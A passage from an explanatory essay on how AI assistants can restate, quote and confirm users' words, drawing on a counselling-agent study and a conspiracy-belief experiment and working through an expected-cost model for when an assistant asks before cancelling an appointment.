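In a small test of this, Jiang and colleagues first coded 289 moments in ten YouTube counselling videos where the counsellor used silence or the timing of a reply. In 27% of them, the counsellor was clarifying something vague or contradictory. Only direct answers were more common, at 29%. After one clarification, the next coded moment was another clarification 41% of the time, so a single question often isn't enough.

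The researchers then built an agent based on GPT-4o that uses two prompts for each message. The first chooses among eight kinds of response and sets the length of the pause before the reply, and the second writes the reply. The agent should choose "Reconfirm" when the user is vague, contradictory or unclear, for example by saying "maybe", "sort of" or "I guess so". It then waits about three seconds and repeats the user's key phrase as a gentle question, and its instructions include "Do not add new interpretations." If a user says, "It's pretty good, I guess... just a bit tiring sometimes," the whole reply should be something like "A bit tiring sometimes?"

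This reply does nearly the opposite of CRBot, which treats "maybe" as a yes. It keeps "a bit" and "sometimes", and it doesn't change "tiring" to "exhausting". But it still changes the emphasis, because the user began with "pretty good" and the agent picked out the complaint. Users who hear only their complaints repeated may well talk mostly about those.

Fifty people tried either this agent or an ordinary version that replied immediately. Two of the researchers later judged which response would have suited each of the first agent's 426 turns.

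| Response | Career conversations | Relationship conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm: repeat the phrase as a question | 41 of 47 correct (87.2%) | 44 of 56 correct (78.6%) |
| Resolve: answer directly | 46 of 49 correct (93.9%) | 39 of 45 correct (86.7%) |
| All eight responses | 196 of 216 correct (90.7%) | 171 of 210 correct (81.4%) |

The agent did worse on relationships, where it is probably harder to tell whether someone is being vague or has said all they want to say. A full test of clarification needs to count both the questions the agent failed to ask and the questions it shouldn't have asked, but these percentages cover only one of the two. The article doesn't make clear whether 47 is the number of times the agent asked, which would leave out the questions it failed to ask, or the number of times it should have asked, which would leave out the unnecessary ones.

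Anyone copying the prompt should also fix a contradiction in it. In the definitions, a question about the top three skills for a project manager is a reason to answer directly, but in the examples, a nearly identical question has the label for acknowledging feelings.

People rated the new agent as a better listener in the career conversations (5.74 out of 7, compared with 5.05), but the ratings didn't differ significantly in the relationship conversations. We can't credit the repeated phrases for the improvement, because the agent also paused, offered encouragement and suggested other ways of seeing a problem. Participants were playing a character from a short written story, so the agent couldn't misrepresent their own experience, and we can learn little from the study about how people react when an agent does.

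### Keeping the user's words in view

An assistant that interprets what a user said can mark the interpretation as a guess. Another prompt in Jiang and colleagues' agent suggests openings such as "It sounds like", and gives an example in which the agent guesses that the user is "at a crossroads" and ends with "is that right?" The hedge shows that the crossroads is the agent's idea. The closing question guards less well against a wrong guess, because counselling clients often just say yes to descriptions they don't really accept. "Do you want to cancel, or find another day?" is better than "You want to cancel, right?", because a polite yes doesn't answer the first question.

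Hedges also tend to disappear when a model rewrites the text again, so quoting the user beside the summary is more durable. A memory entry could read, "May miss Thursday's appointment ('I don't think I can make Thursday')." Readers can then check the summary against the quote. The list of constraints that survived compaction so well stored a piece of the user's text with each rule for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues' agent uses a simpler compromise. When a conversation gets too long, it summarizes the older turns and keeps the latest ones (the last eight, for example) word for word. This protects recent remarks but gives no extra protection to something important from the first message.

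A quotation has to include enough of what the user said to be fair. Quoting only "a bit tiring sometimes" from someone who thinks things are pretty good is misleading, even though the words are exact.

For edits, tracked changes do a similar job by showing the old and new wording together. They would have helped the author whose sentence about perks and cons came back from a grammar check with the two sides swapped. But they work only when there are few changes. If a model rewrites a whole paragraph, the author sees one long deletion followed by one long insertion and has to compare the two from scratch. An editing tool could separate spelling and grammar fixes from changes that might affect the meaning, so that the author knows which ones to read. The model would have to decide which changes affect the meaning, and models don't do that reliably, so the author should still be able to see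 every change.

### Asking people to check a restatement

The assistant can also show people the restatement and ask whether it is right. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this with 2,193 adults in the United States, although their main question was why conversations with AI make people less confident in conspiracy theories. The procedure went like this:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, then explained what had led them to it.
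2. A model condensed both answers into one sentence.
3. The participant rated how confident they were that the sentence was true, from 0 to 100, and answered yes or no to "Did the AI accurately summarize your perspective?"
4. The participant talked with an AI that argued against the theory, then rated the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to write an accurate description that the participant would agree with. They told it to phrase the sentence as an assertion, without judging it or calling it a belief or a conspiracy theory. They also told it to leave short statements mostly alone, cover the main points of long ones, and focus on the basic claim instead of the evidence for it.

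Phrasing everything as an assertion is a deliberate way to remove hedges. "I sort of suspect the moon landing was staged" becomes "The moon landing was staged." That would be a bad memory entry, but here the 0–100 rating records the omitted doubt. An assistant could similarly state a claim plainly and let the user mark how strongly they hold it.

The procedure also separates whether the summary accurately restates what the user said from whether it is true, two questions users can easily confuse. In the six groups that got the standard summary, 5.6% of people called it inaccurate. In the second experiment, which used a different model and a changed prompt, 88 of the 1,017 people who had passed the earlier checks (8.7%) called it inaccurate. Both figures probably underestimate how many summaries were wrong, since some people will have said yes out of politeness or haste. Nobody got a chance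 to correct their summary, and the second experiment excluded the 88 people. An assistant can't exclude a user it has misunderstood, so it should ask what to change.

The wording of the summary could also distort the measured change in belief. Suppose the summary is "The moon landing was staged, because the flag was waving." A participant who learns that the flag hung from a horizontal rod might lower their rating because the reason is wrong, while still believing the landing was staged. Costello and colleagues therefore tried two other versions.

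| Version | How it differed | People | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 333 | 10.9 points |
| Abstracted | The prompt banned any mention of specific evidence, unless it was integral to the theory | 164 | 13.3 points |
| Belief first | The model summarized only the first answer, and people rated the sentence before explaining their evidence | 137 | 10.3 points |

Belief fell slightly more with the abstracted sentence. It should have fallen less if people had mostly been giving up on particular reasons, so the wording doesn't explain the main effect. Rating the same sentence twice doesn't explain it either, because in the second experiment belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with the AI, but by only 1.4 points among those who talked with it about something unrelated.

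Wording could still have smaller effects, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. The standard and abstracted prompts were also fairly similar, because the standard one already told the model not to focus on evidence, though its sentences often included some anyway. The belief-first sentences were ten words shorter on average, and about five people (3.6%) called them inaccurate, too few to show that shorter summaries are better.

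The survey made it unclear whose words people were rating. The first rating came with a note that the question was about the original theory, not the quality of the summary, so someone who disliked the sentence may have rated their own version of the belief. The second rating introduced the model's sentence with the words "you suggested that", which was false for people who had called it inaccurate and stayed in the first experiment. A few bad sentences matter little to the results because they are averages over hundreds of people, but when an assistant stores a bad sentence about a single user, there is no averaging to reduce the error.

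Developers can use the same kind of check before a task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start of its response, so that the user can redirect it while it is still working. This takes the user less time than answering a question, because a user who agrees with the plan doesn't have to do anything. Silence is therefore weak evidence that the user has read the plan.

### One request at low and high stakes

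The Thursday message shows how the choice depends on the situation. Suppose that the assistant's best guess is that the user wants to cancel. Let

- p be the chance that the guess is wrong,
- d be the chance that the user notices in time,
- F be the cost of fixing a mistake they notice,
- H be the harm from one they don't notice.

The expected cost of guessing is

p × [d × F + (1 − d) × H]

The assistant should ask if guessing would lose the user more time on average than answering a question. The numbers in this example are invented. Answering a question takes the user one minute, including the interruption, and so does fixing a mistake they notice. The guess is wrong 20% of the time. If the appointment is a haircut, the user spends 30 minutes rebooking after an unnoticed mistake. If it is a hospital scan with a long waiting list, the user would give up 1,000 minutes to avoid losing the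 slot. The user notices 90% of mistakes when the assistant shows them a draft, but only 10% when it sends the email directly.

| Situation | Expected cost of guessing | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|
| Haircut, user sees a draft | 0.8 minutes | 25.6% |
| Haircut, assistant sends directly | 5.4 minutes | 3.7% |
| Scan, user sees a draft | 20.2 minutes | 1.0% |
| Scan, assistant sends directly | 180 minutes | 0.1% |

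For the haircut with a draft, 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30) = 0.78 minutes, which is less than one minute, so the assistant should write the cancellation. In the other three cases it should ask. Either higher stakes or a lower chance of noticing is enough on its own to change the answer. The assistant would have to be 99.9% sure before sending a cancellation for the scan directly, and "I don't think I can make Thursday" doesn't justify that much confidence.

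The calculation assumes that users answer questions carefully. If an assistant asks about everything, users will learn to click yes without reading, and its questions will catch fewer mistakes. That is a good reason to save questions for cases like the scan.

When the assistant can't reach the user to ask, quoting them is sometimes a reasonable alternative. The assistant could write to the hospital, "The patient says, 'I don't think I can make Thursday.' Please keep the appointment until they confirm." This preserves the patient's doubt, and the appointment can still be cancelled later. Without the second sentence, a receptionist would have to guess what the patient wants and might reasonably cancel.

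If the assistant asks, it has to state its guess in the question. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, shows the user the merchant, items, total and card before an agent pays, and requires the user to authorize the purchase with their face or fingerprint. For the scan, the equivalent question is "Cancel Thursday's scan and give up the slot?" If the assistant asks only "Shall I let them know?", the user will say yes, because they asked for that, and may still lose the appointment.
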